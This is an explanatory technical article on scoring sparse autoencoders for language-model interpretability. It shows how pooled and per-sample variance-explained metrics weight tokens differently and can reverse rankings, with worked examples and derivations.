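# How averaging choices in variance-explained scores affect the ranking of sparse autoencoders

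## Sparse autoencoders and how their reconstructions are scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list called a dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs because a single direction often matches something a person can name, such as a topic or "words that start with S". There may be dozens of SAEs for one spot in one model, and researchers rank them partly by the percentage of the variance in the activations that their reconstructions capture. Calculating that percentage involves averaging errors over a very large number of tokens, and there is more than one defensible way to do so.

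### From text to a sparse code and back

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of $d$ numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector at that layer. An SAE reconstructs each vector separately (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

Many SAEs work on the residual stream, which is a running total. Each layer of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their outputs to the total. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as

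$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector. Nothing in this sum forces the vectors of different tokens to have similar lengths.

Individual coordinates of these vectors rarely have a clear meaning. A popular explanation (still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues point out) is that models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for those concepts overlap. SAEs are designed around this hypothesis. An SAE has $M$ directions, with $M$ much larger than $d$, and should need only a few of them for any one token.

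The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a code $f(x)$ with $M$ entries, most of them zero. The decoder turns the code back into a vector $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the elements of the dictionary. Each entry of the code is the coefficient on one element, and an element "fires" on a token when its coefficient is not zero. The function $\sigma$ determines which elements fire. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares over 200 SAEs, uses dictionaries of roughly 4,000 to 65,000 elements. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 16 million elements, trained on activations from GPT-4.

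Training usually minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first part is the token's squared error $e$, the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second part penalises codes with too many active entries, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Early SAEs used the sum of the coefficients' absolute values (the L1 norm) as $S$ instead of a count of the nonzero entries, because a count is flat almost everywhere and so gives gradient descent no signal.

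That substitute has a cost. Take an SAE with a single element, a target value of 1 and $\lambda = 1$. Training then minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, and the minimum sits at $f = 1/2$, even though $f = 1$ would reconstruct the target perfectly. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use this example to illustrate what the field knows as shrinkage: the L1 penalty makes coefficients systematically too small. (It also leaves a loophole, since an SAE could halve all its coefficients and double the length of its directions. The usual fix is to hold every direction at length one.)

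### Which elements fire

Much recent work on SAE design concerns $\sigma$ and the penalty used with it, and six designs recur. An element's raw score is the number the encoder computes for it before applying $\sigma$.

- In a ReLU SAE, an element fires whenever its raw score is above zero, and the L1 penalty keeps most scores from getting there.
- A Gated SAE has one path that switches elements on or off and another that sets their coefficients, so that the penalty bears only on the switching.
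- A JumpReLU SAE gives every element its own learned threshold, and the element fires when its raw score exceeds it.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest raw scores for each token and sets the rest to zero, with no sparsity penalty at all.
- A BatchTopK SAE pools the scores of a whole batch of $B$ tokens during training and keeps the $Bk$ largest, so one token may get more than $k$ active elements and another fewer.
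- The Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench use the BatchTopK rule inside a hierarchical dictionary, which learns broad and narrow concepts side by side.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) presents BatchTopK's flexible budget as a way to give complex tokens more elements and simple tokens fewer, while keeping the same average as TopK. Two SAEs can therefore have identical average sparsity but distribute their active elements, and presumably their errors, quite differently over the tokens.

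Transcoders and crosscoders also use a sparse code, but their targets differ from an SAE's. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and reconstructs the MLP's output. A crosscoder encodes the activations of several layers into one shared code and reconstructs each of those layers from it. Both still approximate a target vector for every token, so the scores below also apply to them.

### Measuring sparsity and error

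The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of dictionary elements active per token. For $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert f(x_t) \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts nonzero entries. A low L0 means a sparse code. For a TopK SAE, L0 is simply $k$ (barring the odd case where one of the top scores is zero).

The simplest measure of error is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of $e$ over tokens. It works well enough for comparing two SAEs on the same activations, but it depends on the scale of those activations. Multiplying every activation and its reconstruction by 10 multiplies the MSE by 100, even though the reconstruction is just as good. An MSE of 3 might therefore be excellent at one layer and useless at another.

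Statistics has an old remedy for this, the coefficient of determination or $R^2$. In one dimension, with observed values $y_t$, predictions $\hat{y}_t$ and observed mean $\bar{y}$,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}.$$

The denominator of $R^2$ is the total squared error of a baseline that always predicts the mean. For the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, the mean is 4 and the baseline's squared errors are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. If the actual predictions are 2, 3, 5 and 6, their squared errors add up to 2, so $R^2 = 1 - 2/20 = 0.9$. Perfect predictions score 1, the baseline scores 0, and anything worse than the baseline scores below 0. The score has no units because it depends on the ratio of two errors measured in the same units.

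The explained variance, $R^2$, is 1 minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0.1 here. SAE researchers extend this to vectors by replacing squared differences with squared distances. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, describes FVU as the reconstruction loss relative to that of always predicting the dataset mean, and Gao and colleagues normalise their errors by the same kind of baseline. With a whole dataset of vectors, researchers have to choose at which step to divide.

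All of these measures stop at the activations. A small error could still fall on exactly the part of the vector that the language model relies on, so researchers also test what the reconstruction does to the model's predictions. They run the model on ordinary text, replace the activations at the SAE's layer with the reconstructions, and let the later layers continue from there. The outcome is a cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the token that actually comes next. SAEBench turns it into a score, the loss recovered:

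$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H^*$ is the model's loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations, $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace them, and $H_{\text{orig}}$ is its loss when the activations are left unchanged. An SAE that reconstructs the activations perfectly scores 1, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0.

Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that $H_0$ is very high, and almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose the untouched model has a loss of 2, zeroing raises it to 12, and the reconstructions raise it to 2.5. Loss recovered is then $(2.5 - 12)/(2 - 12) = 0.95$, though a rise from 2 to 2.5 is serious damage to a language model. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-element SAE scored 98.2% on this scale, yet GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in had a loss that corresponds to only 10% of GPT-4's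 pretraining compute. Partly to avoid this problem, some papers report the increase in loss, $H^* - H_{\text{orig}}$, which was the primary fidelity metric in *Jumping Ahead*.

### The sparsity-fidelity curve

An SAE can nearly always reconstruct its input better by using more active elements (a higher L0). *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of SAEs on language models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, found that explained variance rose steadily with L0 across layers. A fidelity score therefore means very little without the L0, and researchers usually plot one against the other.

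To draw the curve, researchers fix an architecture and a dictionary size and train a series of SAEs, each with a different $\lambda$ (or $k$). Each SAE gives one point, with L0 on the horizontal axis and some measure of fidelity on the vertical. A second architecture gives a second curve. If its fidelity is better at every L0, the second architecture is a Pareto improvement over the first.

Papers have mostly argued for new architectures this way. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active elements as the ReLU baseline for comparable fidelity, but later gaps were smaller. In *Jumping Ahead*, on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs were at least as good as TopK SAEs at a given L0 and often slightly better. When the curves are this close, how fidelity is measured can affect which SAE ranks higher.

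Researchers rely heavily on this plot mainly because nobody has a list of the "true" directions inside a language model to compare a dictionary with, whereas error and sparsity need no labels and are already what the training loss targets. The curve is a proxy, and its limits are well known. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible vector its own element, but nobody would learn anything from it. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a less extreme example in two dimensions, proving that two reconstructions can have the same L0 and the same squared error while each distorts a different coordinate, so which one is better depends on which coordinate a user wants to read. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient", and SAEBench adds tests of whether the elements are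 interpretable and useful.

Researchers still use the curve despite the criticism. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, compares SAEs by plotting fidelity at L0 values of 80 and 160, and one of its two fidelity measures is the fraction of variance explained.

### One percentage for many tokens

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits activation variance into the part along the first principal component (the direction in which the activations vary most) and the rest, which it calls content variance. SAEs on the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. These figures imply that content variance is only about 0.1% of the total, so an SAE can reconstruct it poorly and still explain nearly all of the total variance.

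Weighting tokens raises the same problem as weighting directions. The evaluation in *Jumping Ahead* used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about two million activation vectors before special tokens such as padding were removed. Some of these vectors lie much farther from the dataset mean than others. Whether normalising the data evens this out depends on the method. Gao and colleagues scale each vector separately to length one, while scaling a whole dataset by one constant leaves the vectors' relative sizes unchanged.

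A squared error of 4 is 1% of the squared distance from the mean for a token where that distance is 400, but 80% for a token where it is 5. Combining two million such pairs into one percentage requires choosing how much weight each token gets. This choice can affect which SAE scores highest, because the SAE that best reconstructs tokens far from the mean may not be the best on tokens close to it.

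## Pooled and per-sample variance explained

Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the activation vectors of $N$ tokens at one layer, $\mu$ their mean, and $\hat{x}_t$ a dictionary's reconstruction of $x_t$. Both ways of scoring the dictionary start from the same quantities for each token:

$$e_t = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2, \qquad w_t = \lVert x_t - \mu \rVert_2^2, \qquad r_t = \frac{e_t}{w_t}.$$

The squared error $e_t$ is the reconstruction term of the training loss. The token variance $w_t$ is the squared error of the $R^2$ baseline, which predicts $\mu$ for every token. A single token has no spread, but we call $w_t$ a variance because its average over all tokens is the variance of the dataset. The relative error $r_t$ is the FVU of a single token. Token variance depends only on the activations, so it is the same for every dictionary in a comparison.

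Pooled FVU adds up the errors, adds up the variances, and divides once:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{N} e_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{N} w_t}.$$

Per-sample FVU divides for every token and then takes the plain average:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{per-sample}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{e_t}{w_t} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t.$$

School marks have the same ambiguity. A student who gets 90 out of 100 on an exam and 1 out of 5 on a quiz has 91 of the 105 points, or 87%. The average of the two percentages, 90% and 20%, is 55%. Both calculations are correct, but they give very different impressions of the student.

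In code, the whole difference is whether the division comes before or after the mean over tokens:

```
e = sum over coordinates of (x - x_hat)^2    # one number per token
w = sum over coordinates of (x - mu)^2       # one number per token

pooled     = mean(e) / mean(w)    # mean over tokens, then divide
per_sample = mean(e / w)          # divide, then mean over tokens
```

(The pooled line uses means where the formula has sums. Dividing top and bottom by $N$ changes nothing.)

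Papers write the pooled score in several ways, all of which are the same quantity. *REINS* (2026), a study of steering language models with SAE directions, multiplies the ratio of sums by 100 and calls the result normalised mean squared error. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), which applies SAEs to a model of images and text, divides mean squared error by the variance of the dataset. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which released a large suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, defines the score in words, as *Jumping Ahead* does.

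"Normalised mean squared error" can also mean a ratio for one token. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for a token's squared error divided by the squared length of its activation vector, and then aggregates these ratios into one loss per SAE. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) uses it for the ratio of the unsquared lengths, so a token that scores 0.04 under the first formula scores 0.2 under the second. Both formulas divide token by token, but neither is exactly $r$, because neither subtracts the mean from the activation in the denominator. Readers have to check a paper's formula, or preferably its code, to know which kind of average it reports.

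### How much each token counts

Since $e_t = w_t r_t$, the pooled score is also an average of relative errors:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{w_t}{\sum_s w_s}\, r_t.$$

In pooled FVU, each token's weight is its share of the total variance, so the weights add up to 1. In per-sample FVU, every token has weight $1/N$. The two scores therefore average the same relative errors and differ only in the weights.

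The weights can be very uneven. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports explained variance as a ratio of sums (with squared lengths in place of $w$), and notes that a few tokens have activations ten to a hundred times longer than any other token's. Weights grow with the square of length, so a token whose activation is a hundred times longer than the rest counts as much as 10,000 other tokens. If one token in a thousand were like that, it would carry about 91% of the weight in the pooled score and 0.1% in the per-sample score. The paper excludes these tokens because they would otherwise dominate the result, even though they make up fewer than one in a thousand.

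It also helps to write per-sample FVU in terms of squared errors:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{per-sample}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{1}{w_t}\, e_t.$$

The per-sample score weights each unit of squared error by $1/w_t$, so an error of a given size lowers the score more on a token close to the mean than on one far from it. In the pooled score, a unit of squared error lowers the score by the same amount on every token. Which score "treats tokens equally" therefore depends on whether one counts squared errors or relative errors.

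The scores also respond differently when a single token is rescaled. Dividing all activations by one fixed number, as Lieberum and colleagues do during training, changes neither score because it multiplies every $e$ and every $w$ by the same factor. Now suppose that only one token's deviation from the mean and its reconstruction error grow tenfold, while $\mu$ stays fixed. Its $e$ and $w$ both rise by a factor of 100, so its relative error and the per-sample FVU don't change. In the pooled score, this token now counts 100 times as much relative to each of the others.

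The algebra behind the pooled weights works for any way of cutting the total variance into parts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cuts it by direction, with $p$ the share of variance along the first principal component:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = p\, \text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-p)\, \text{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

Nearly all the variance was in the first term, so the headline figure for the paper's SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B understated the content error by a factor of about 890. Dividing by $w_t$ for each token does not directly fix this, because $w_t$ and $e_t$ are both sums over all directions. Per-sample FVU evens out the weights of tokens, but large directions still have a large weight within each token.

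Both scores are 0 for a perfect dictionary and 1 for one that always outputs $\mu$, but they can differ widely for other dictionaries. As the CLIP paper points out, pooled FVU exceeds 1 only if the total squared error exceeds the total variance, which takes a very bad dictionary. A single token can push per-sample FVU above 1. Suppose 99 tokens have $w = 100$ and $e = 10$, and one more is very close to the mean, with $w = 0.01$ and $e = 2$. That token's relative error is 200. Per-sample FVU is then about 2.1, which makes the dictionary look much worse than predicting the mean, while pooled FVU is 0.1002.

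### Pooled FVU and mean squared error give the same ranking

Write $\bar{w}$ for the average token variance. Then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t e_t}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t w_t} = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\bar{w}}.$$

On a fixed set of tokens, $\bar{w}$ is a positive constant that is the same for every dictionary. Dictionary 1 therefore has a lower pooled FVU than dictionary 2 exactly when it has a lower mean squared error, and if its mean squared error is 10% lower, its pooled FVU is also 10% lower. Normalising this way makes the error easier to interpret without changing how dictionaries rank.

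This means that many published comparisons already show the pooled ranking, even where nobody computed an FVU. For example, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) proposes SAEs with a new, learned activation function and compares them with 51 "teacher" SAEs from SAEBench, trained on the small model Pythia-160m, using the mean over tokens of the squared error. The new SAEs had lower error in 47 cases, tied in three and lost in one, where the error rose from 2.35 to 2.36. Pooled FVU would have given the same wins and the same loss, with a rise of about 0.4% in the lost case. The per-sample results could be different, and they can't be calculated from those averages.

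The average squared error does put some limits on per-sample FVU. Because $1/w_t$ always lies between $1/w_{\max}$ and $1/w_{\min}$,

$$\frac{\text{MSE}}{w_{\max}} \le \text{FVU}_{\text{per-sample}} \le \frac{\text{MSE}}{w_{\min}}.$$

These limits are close together if the largest token variance is only slightly above the smallest. If it is 20 times the smallest, the limits differ by a factor of 20, which leaves a wide range in which two dictionaries can swap ranks.

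Pooled FVU is equivalent to mean squared error only when the SAEs being compared are evaluated on the same activations. For example, if one SAE has a mean squared error of 8 at a layer where $\bar{w} = 80$, and another has an error of 20 at a layer where $\bar{w} = 400$, the second has the larger error but the better pooled FVU, 0.05 against 0.10. Excluding some tokens, such as those that mark the start of a sequence, also changes $\bar{w}$ and may change which SAE has the lower error on the remaining tokens.

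There is a further link to how SAEs learn. Averaged over those same tokens, the standard training loss is

$$\bar{w} \cdot \text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} + \lambda \cdot (\text{average sparsity penalty}).$$

So apart from the penalty, training an SAE on raw squared error trains it to do well on the pooled score. The loss does not target per-sample FVU, and an SAE can lower its loss by slightly reducing the relative error on tokens far from the mean, even if the relative error on tokens near the mean rises by more.

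### A ten-token example

Suppose there are ten tokens, eight large ones with $w = 100$ and two small ones with $w = 5$. The total variance is $8 \times 100 + 2 \times 5 = 810$. Dictionary A is slightly better on the large tokens, and dictionary B is much better on the small ones.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e$ on each large token | 10 | 12 | A |
| $e$ on each small token | 4 | 1 | B |
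| $r$ on each large token | 0.10 | 0.12 | A |
| $r$ on each small token | 0.80 | 0.20 | B |
| Total squared error | 88 | 98 | A |
| Mean squared error | 8.8 | 9.8 | A |
| Pooled FVU | 88/810 = 0.109 | 98/810 = 0.121 | A |
| Per-sample FVU | (8 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.80)/10 = 0.24 | (8 × 0.12 + 2 × 0.20)/10 = 0.136 | B |

The ranking reverses between the two scores. A has the higher pooled explained variance (89.1% to 87.9%) but the lower per-sample explained variance (76.0% to 86.4%).

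Switching from A to B adds 2 units of squared error on each large token, or 16 in total, and removes 3 units on each small token, or 6 in total. Squared error rises by 10 units overall, so B has the lower pooled score. In relative terms, the same switch adds 0.02 on each large token, or 0.16 in total, and removes 0.60 on each small token, or 1.20 in total. Relative error falls by 1.04 overall, so the ranking reverses and B has a much higher per-sample score.

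The two small tokens are 20% of the tokens but hold only 10 of the 810 units of variance, so they get about 1.2% of the weight in pooled FVU. Even if B reconstructed them perfectly, its pooled FVU would fall only from 0.121 to 0.119, still worse than A's.

### A definition or a bug?

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, set the two formulas side by side in 2025 on the forum LessWrong, in *StefanHex's Shortform* (StefanHex is his user name there). He had compared explained-variance figures from a clustering experiment of his own with SAEBench's figures and got nonsense, and the interpretability researcher Josh Engels pointed out that the definitions differed. Heimersheim labelled the pooled score FVU_A and the per-sample score FVU_B:

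$$\text{FVU}_A = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \lVert x_n - x_{n,\text{pred}} \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{FVU}_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\lVert x_n - x_{n,\text{pred}} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2}.$$

He considered FVU_A the sensible one because its denominator is the variance of the data and it matches the textbook definition. He wrote that FVU_B was the formula in SAEBench and in SAELens, a library for training and evaluating SAEs. He said it gives more weight to samples close to the mean, and that he and his fellow researcher Lucius Bushnaq "couldn't think of a nice quantity it corresponds to". But the expected relative error on a randomly drawn token seems a reasonable candidate, whether or not it is useful.

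Some readers doubted that the software computed FVU_B at all. One linked to a line of the SAELens code that sums the numerator and denominator separately, which looks like the pooled score, and suggested filing a bug report if the library did something else elsewhere. Heimersheim replied that those sums run over the coordinates of a vector, not over the samples. The code stores the resulting ratios and later takes their mean. The mistake is easy to make because a sum over coordinates looks much like a sum over tokens in code, and the averaging step that distinguishes the two scores comes several lines after the division.

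Another commenter accepted that FVU_B existed but would have been "very surprised" if it were a definition rather than a bug, because it is not a fraction of the variance and its denominators can easily be zero or very close to zero. Heimersheim's impression was that people saw the formulas as alternative definitions to choose between. He also said he was in touch with SAEBench's developers about changing the formula or offering both.

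Whether FVU_B was a bug depends on what the programmers meant to compute, which cannot be determined from the formula alone. Researchers do divide token by token on purpose, as Zaher and colleagues did. The objection to the name is harder to answer. Dictionary A leaves 88 of 810 units of variance unexplained. Its per-sample score of 0.24 is an average of ten fractions with different denominators, not a share of those 810 units, so calling it the "fraction of variance unexplained" could lead readers to mistake it for the pooled figure. Tiny denominators can also inflate the average, as the token with a relative error of 200 illustrates, but how much this matters in practice depends on how close real activations come to their mean.

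Heimersheim expected the choice to make little difference to comparisons between SAEs as long as everyone used the same formula, because the two scores were roughly proportional for the SAEs he plotted. He added the condition that a dictionary must not do systematically better or worse on tokens closer to the mean. Dictionaries A and B both violate this condition. A's relative error is 8 times as high on the small tokens as on the large ones, and B's is about 1.7 times as high.

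## When the two scores diverge and when a ranking reverses

Survey statisticians worked out an exact version of Heimersheim's condition in 1954, for reasons that had nothing to do with neural networks.

They were studying ratio estimation, a way to estimate totals that nobody can count directly. The mathematician Pierre Laplace used it to estimate the population of France. Births were on record almost everywhere but inhabitants were not, so he took a sample of communes (small administrative districts), worked out the number of inhabitants per annual birth, and used that ratio to scale up from births to people. Brewer and Gregoire (2009), in *Introduction to Survey Sampling*, give his ratio as a little over 28.35, and Brewer (2014), in *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*, dates the population estimate to 1802.

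Laplace divided total inhabitants by total births. He could also have calculated inhabitants per birth in each commune and averaged the results, which would have given a village as much weight as a town. Statisticians call the two options the ratio of sums and the mean of ratios. If squared error takes the place of inhabitants and token variance the place of births, the ratio of sums is pooled FVU and the mean of ratios is per-sample FVU. Much of what statisticians know about the pair therefore carries over to dictionaries. (The topic is big enough to fill a chapter of a standard textbook, Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* (1977).)

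### The gap is a covariance

For any two lists of numbers, the mean of the products equals the product of the means plus the covariance. Applied to relative error and token variance, with bars for means over tokens, this gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t w_t = \bar{r}\,\bar{w} + \text{Cov}(r, w), \qquad \text{Cov}(r,w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} (r_t - \bar{r})(w_t - \bar{w}).$$

Since $r_t w_t = e_t$, the left side is the mean squared error. Dividing everything by $\bar{w}$ turns the left side into pooled FVU and the first term on the right into per-sample FVU, so

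$$\text{FVU}_{\text{per-sample}} - \text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(r, w)}{\bar{w}}.$$

This holds exactly for any dictionary and any set of tokens. If relative error tends to be lower on tokens far from the mean, the covariance is negative and the per-sample score is the higher of the two. The reverse is true if relative error tends to be higher on those tokens.

In the ten-token example, $\bar{w} = 81$. Dictionary A has a mean squared error of 8.8 and a mean relative error of 0.24, so its covariance is $8.8 - 0.24 \times 81 = -10.64$ and the gap is $10.64/81 = 0.131$. For dictionary B, the covariance is $9.8 - 0.136 \times 81 = -1.216$ and the gap is 0.015. Both gaps match the differences between the scores in the table.

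Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations separates what depends on the dictionary from what does not:

$$\text{gap} = -\,\text{corr}(r, w) \times \text{sd}(r) \times \frac{\text{sd}(w)}{\bar{w}}.$$

The last factor is the coefficient of variation of $w$, which measures how much $w$ varies across tokens. It is the same for every dictionary in a comparison (0.469 in the example). The correlation is $-1$ for both A and B because the example has only two kinds of token. Their gaps therefore differ only because the spread of relative error is 0.28 for A and 0.032 for B. If any of the three factors is zero, the two scores are equal.

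The formula comes from H. O. Hartley and A. Ross, who, like Laplace, wanted to estimate a ratio of totals. They treated the covariance term as the bias from averaging the individual ratios instead. Worthley (1967), in *Unbiased Ratio-Type Estimators*, goes through their derivation, which shows that this bias does not depend on the sample size. Visiting more communes makes the mean of ratios more precise, but it converges to a different number from the ratio of totals. Hartley and Ross estimated the covariance from the sample and corrected for it. Applied to a complete set of tokens, their correction turns per-sample FVU into pooled FVU.

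Evaluating a dictionary on more text therefore does not close the gap. On ten million tokens with the same 80:20 mix, A would still score 0.24 per sample and 0.109 pooled. "Bias" may be the wrong word for this gap, because Hartley and Ross had agreed in advance to estimate the ratio of totals, while people who evaluate SAEs have not agreed on a target. For SAEs, the covariance term is the difference between two possible targets, the expected relative error of a random token and the expected squared error divided by the expected variance.

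For the two scores to be roughly proportional, as in Heimersheim's plot, it is enough that the gap between them is the same fraction of the pooled score for every SAE. Zero covariance is a stronger condition that would make the scores equal. A set of SAEs could all do much worse on tokens near the mean and still have proportional scores, as long as they all do worse in the same way.

### The condition for a reversal

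Rankings depend on differences between dictionaries. Let $d_t$ be dictionary 1's relative error on token $t$ minus dictionary 2's. The difference between their per-sample scores is the plain mean of $d$, and the difference between their pooled scores is the mean of $d$ weighted by token variance:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} d_t, \qquad \bar{d}_w = \frac{\sum_t w_t d_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

The ranking reverses exactly when these two means have opposite signs. Applying the covariance identity to $d$ in place of $r$ gives

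$$\bar{d}_w = \bar{d} + \frac{\text{Cov}(d, w)}{\bar{w}},$$

so a reversal requires a covariance term that has the opposite sign from $\bar{d}$ and is larger in size. One dictionary's advantage has to be concentrated on large tokens or on small ones, and strongly enough to outweigh its rival's average lead.

With A as dictionary 1 and B as dictionary 2, $d$ is $-0.02$ on the eight large tokens and $+0.60$ on the two small ones. The plain mean is $+0.104$, which favours B, but adding the covariance term of $-0.116$ gives a weighted mean of $-0.012$, which favours A. The same condition may be easier to check against published numbers when written in terms of each dictionary's gap, its pooled score minus its per-sample score. A's pooled score is 0.012 higher than B's, but its gap is 0.116 larger, so its per-sample score is 0.104 lower.

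When there are only two sizes of token, the condition becomes a simple window. Suppose a share $q$ of tokens is small, with variance $w_S$, and the rest are large, with variance $w_L$. One dictionary has a relative error lower by $a$ on the large tokens, and the other has one lower by $b$ on the small tokens. The ranking reverses if

$$\frac{1-q}{q} \;<\; \frac{b}{a} \;<\; \frac{1-q}{q} \cdot \frac{w_L}{w_S}.$$

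If $b/a$ is below the window, the dictionary that is better on large tokens ranks higher on both scores, and if it is above the window, the other dictionary does. In the example, the window runs from 4 to 80 and $b/a = 0.60/0.02 = 30$, so the ranking reverses. If B's advantage on the small tokens were only 0.06, the ratio would be 3 and A would rank higher on both scores. The upper end of the window is $w_L/w_S$ times the lower end, so the window widens as the tokens become more unequal and is empty when they are equal.

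A dictionary's two scores can differ widely without putting its rank in doubt. Suppose dictionary 1's relative error is a constant multiple $c$ of dictionary 2's on every token. Then $d_t = (c-1)\,r_t$, where $r_t$ is dictionary 2's relative error. Since relative errors are never negative, both means of $d$ have the sign of $c - 1$, so the ranking cannot reverse. For example, a dictionary with half of A's relative error on every token would score 0.12 per sample and 0.054 pooled. These scores differ by more than a factor of two, but each is half of A's corresponding score.

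If dictionary 1 has a lower relative error than dictionary 2 on some tokens and never a higher one, it ranks higher under every weighted average with positive weights. So two dictionaries can swap ranks only if each is better on some tokens. Even then, they may still not swap if the tokens where dictionary 1 does better are no larger or smaller, on average, than the others, because $\text{Cov}(d,w)$ may be close to zero.

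There is also a limit on how large a lead can be and still reverse. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

$$|\bar{d}| < \text{sd}(d) \times \frac{\text{sd}(w)}{\bar{w}}$$

must hold for any reversal. In the example the right side is 0.116, just above B's per-sample lead of 0.104. Had B's lead been 0.12 with the same spreads, the pooled score would have favoured B too.

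### When error grows more slowly than variance

Real activations come in a continuous range of sizes, and the following toy model covers that case. It is an illustration, not a published result or a fit to measured activations.

Suppose a dictionary's squared error on a token follows a power law in the token's variance $w$, $e = c\,w^g$, where $g$ is the error exponent. If $g = 1$, error is proportional to variance, so relative error is the same for every token. If $g$ is below 1, relative error falls as variance increases. At $g = 0.8$, a token with 16 times the variance has about 9 times the squared error, so its relative error is 43% lower.

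Suppose also that $w$ is lognormal, meaning that $\log w$ has a normal distribution, with mean $m$ and variance $s$. The average of any power of $w$ is then

$$E[w^k] = \exp\!\left(km + \tfrac{1}{2}k^2 s\right).$$

Per-sample FVU is the average of $e/w = c\,w^{g-1}$, and pooled FVU is the average of $c\,w^g$ divided by the average of $w$:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{per-sample}} = c\,\exp\!\left((g-1)m + \tfrac{1}{2}(g-1)^2 s\right), \qquad \text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}} = c\,\exp\!\left((g-1)m + \tfrac{1}{2}(g^2-1)s\right).$$

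Most of this cancels on division, and what remains is

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{per-sample}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}}} = \exp\big((1-g)\,s\big).$$

If $s = 0.5$, 95% of tokens are within a factor of four of the median. If dictionary 1 has a pooled FVU of 0.20 and $g = 0.8$, its per-sample FVU is $0.20 \times \exp(0.1) = 0.221$. If dictionary 2 has a pooled FVU of 0.21 and $g = 1$, its per-sample FVU is also 0.21. Dictionary 1 therefore ranks first on pooled FVU but second on per-sample FVU, although neither dictionary behaves unusually on any particular token.

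In general, if dictionary 1 has the better pooled score, it loses on the per-sample score when

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled},2}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled},1}} < \exp\big((g_2 - g_1)\,s\big).$$

Only the difference between the exponents affects the ranking. Two dictionaries that both have $g = 0.6$ both look 22% worse on the per-sample score at $s = 0.5$, so they keep their order. The table gives the largest pooled lead that could be reversed, measured as the percentage by which the worse dictionary's pooled FVU exceeds the better one's.

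| Difference in error exponent | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.20 | 10.5% | 22.1% | 49.2% |

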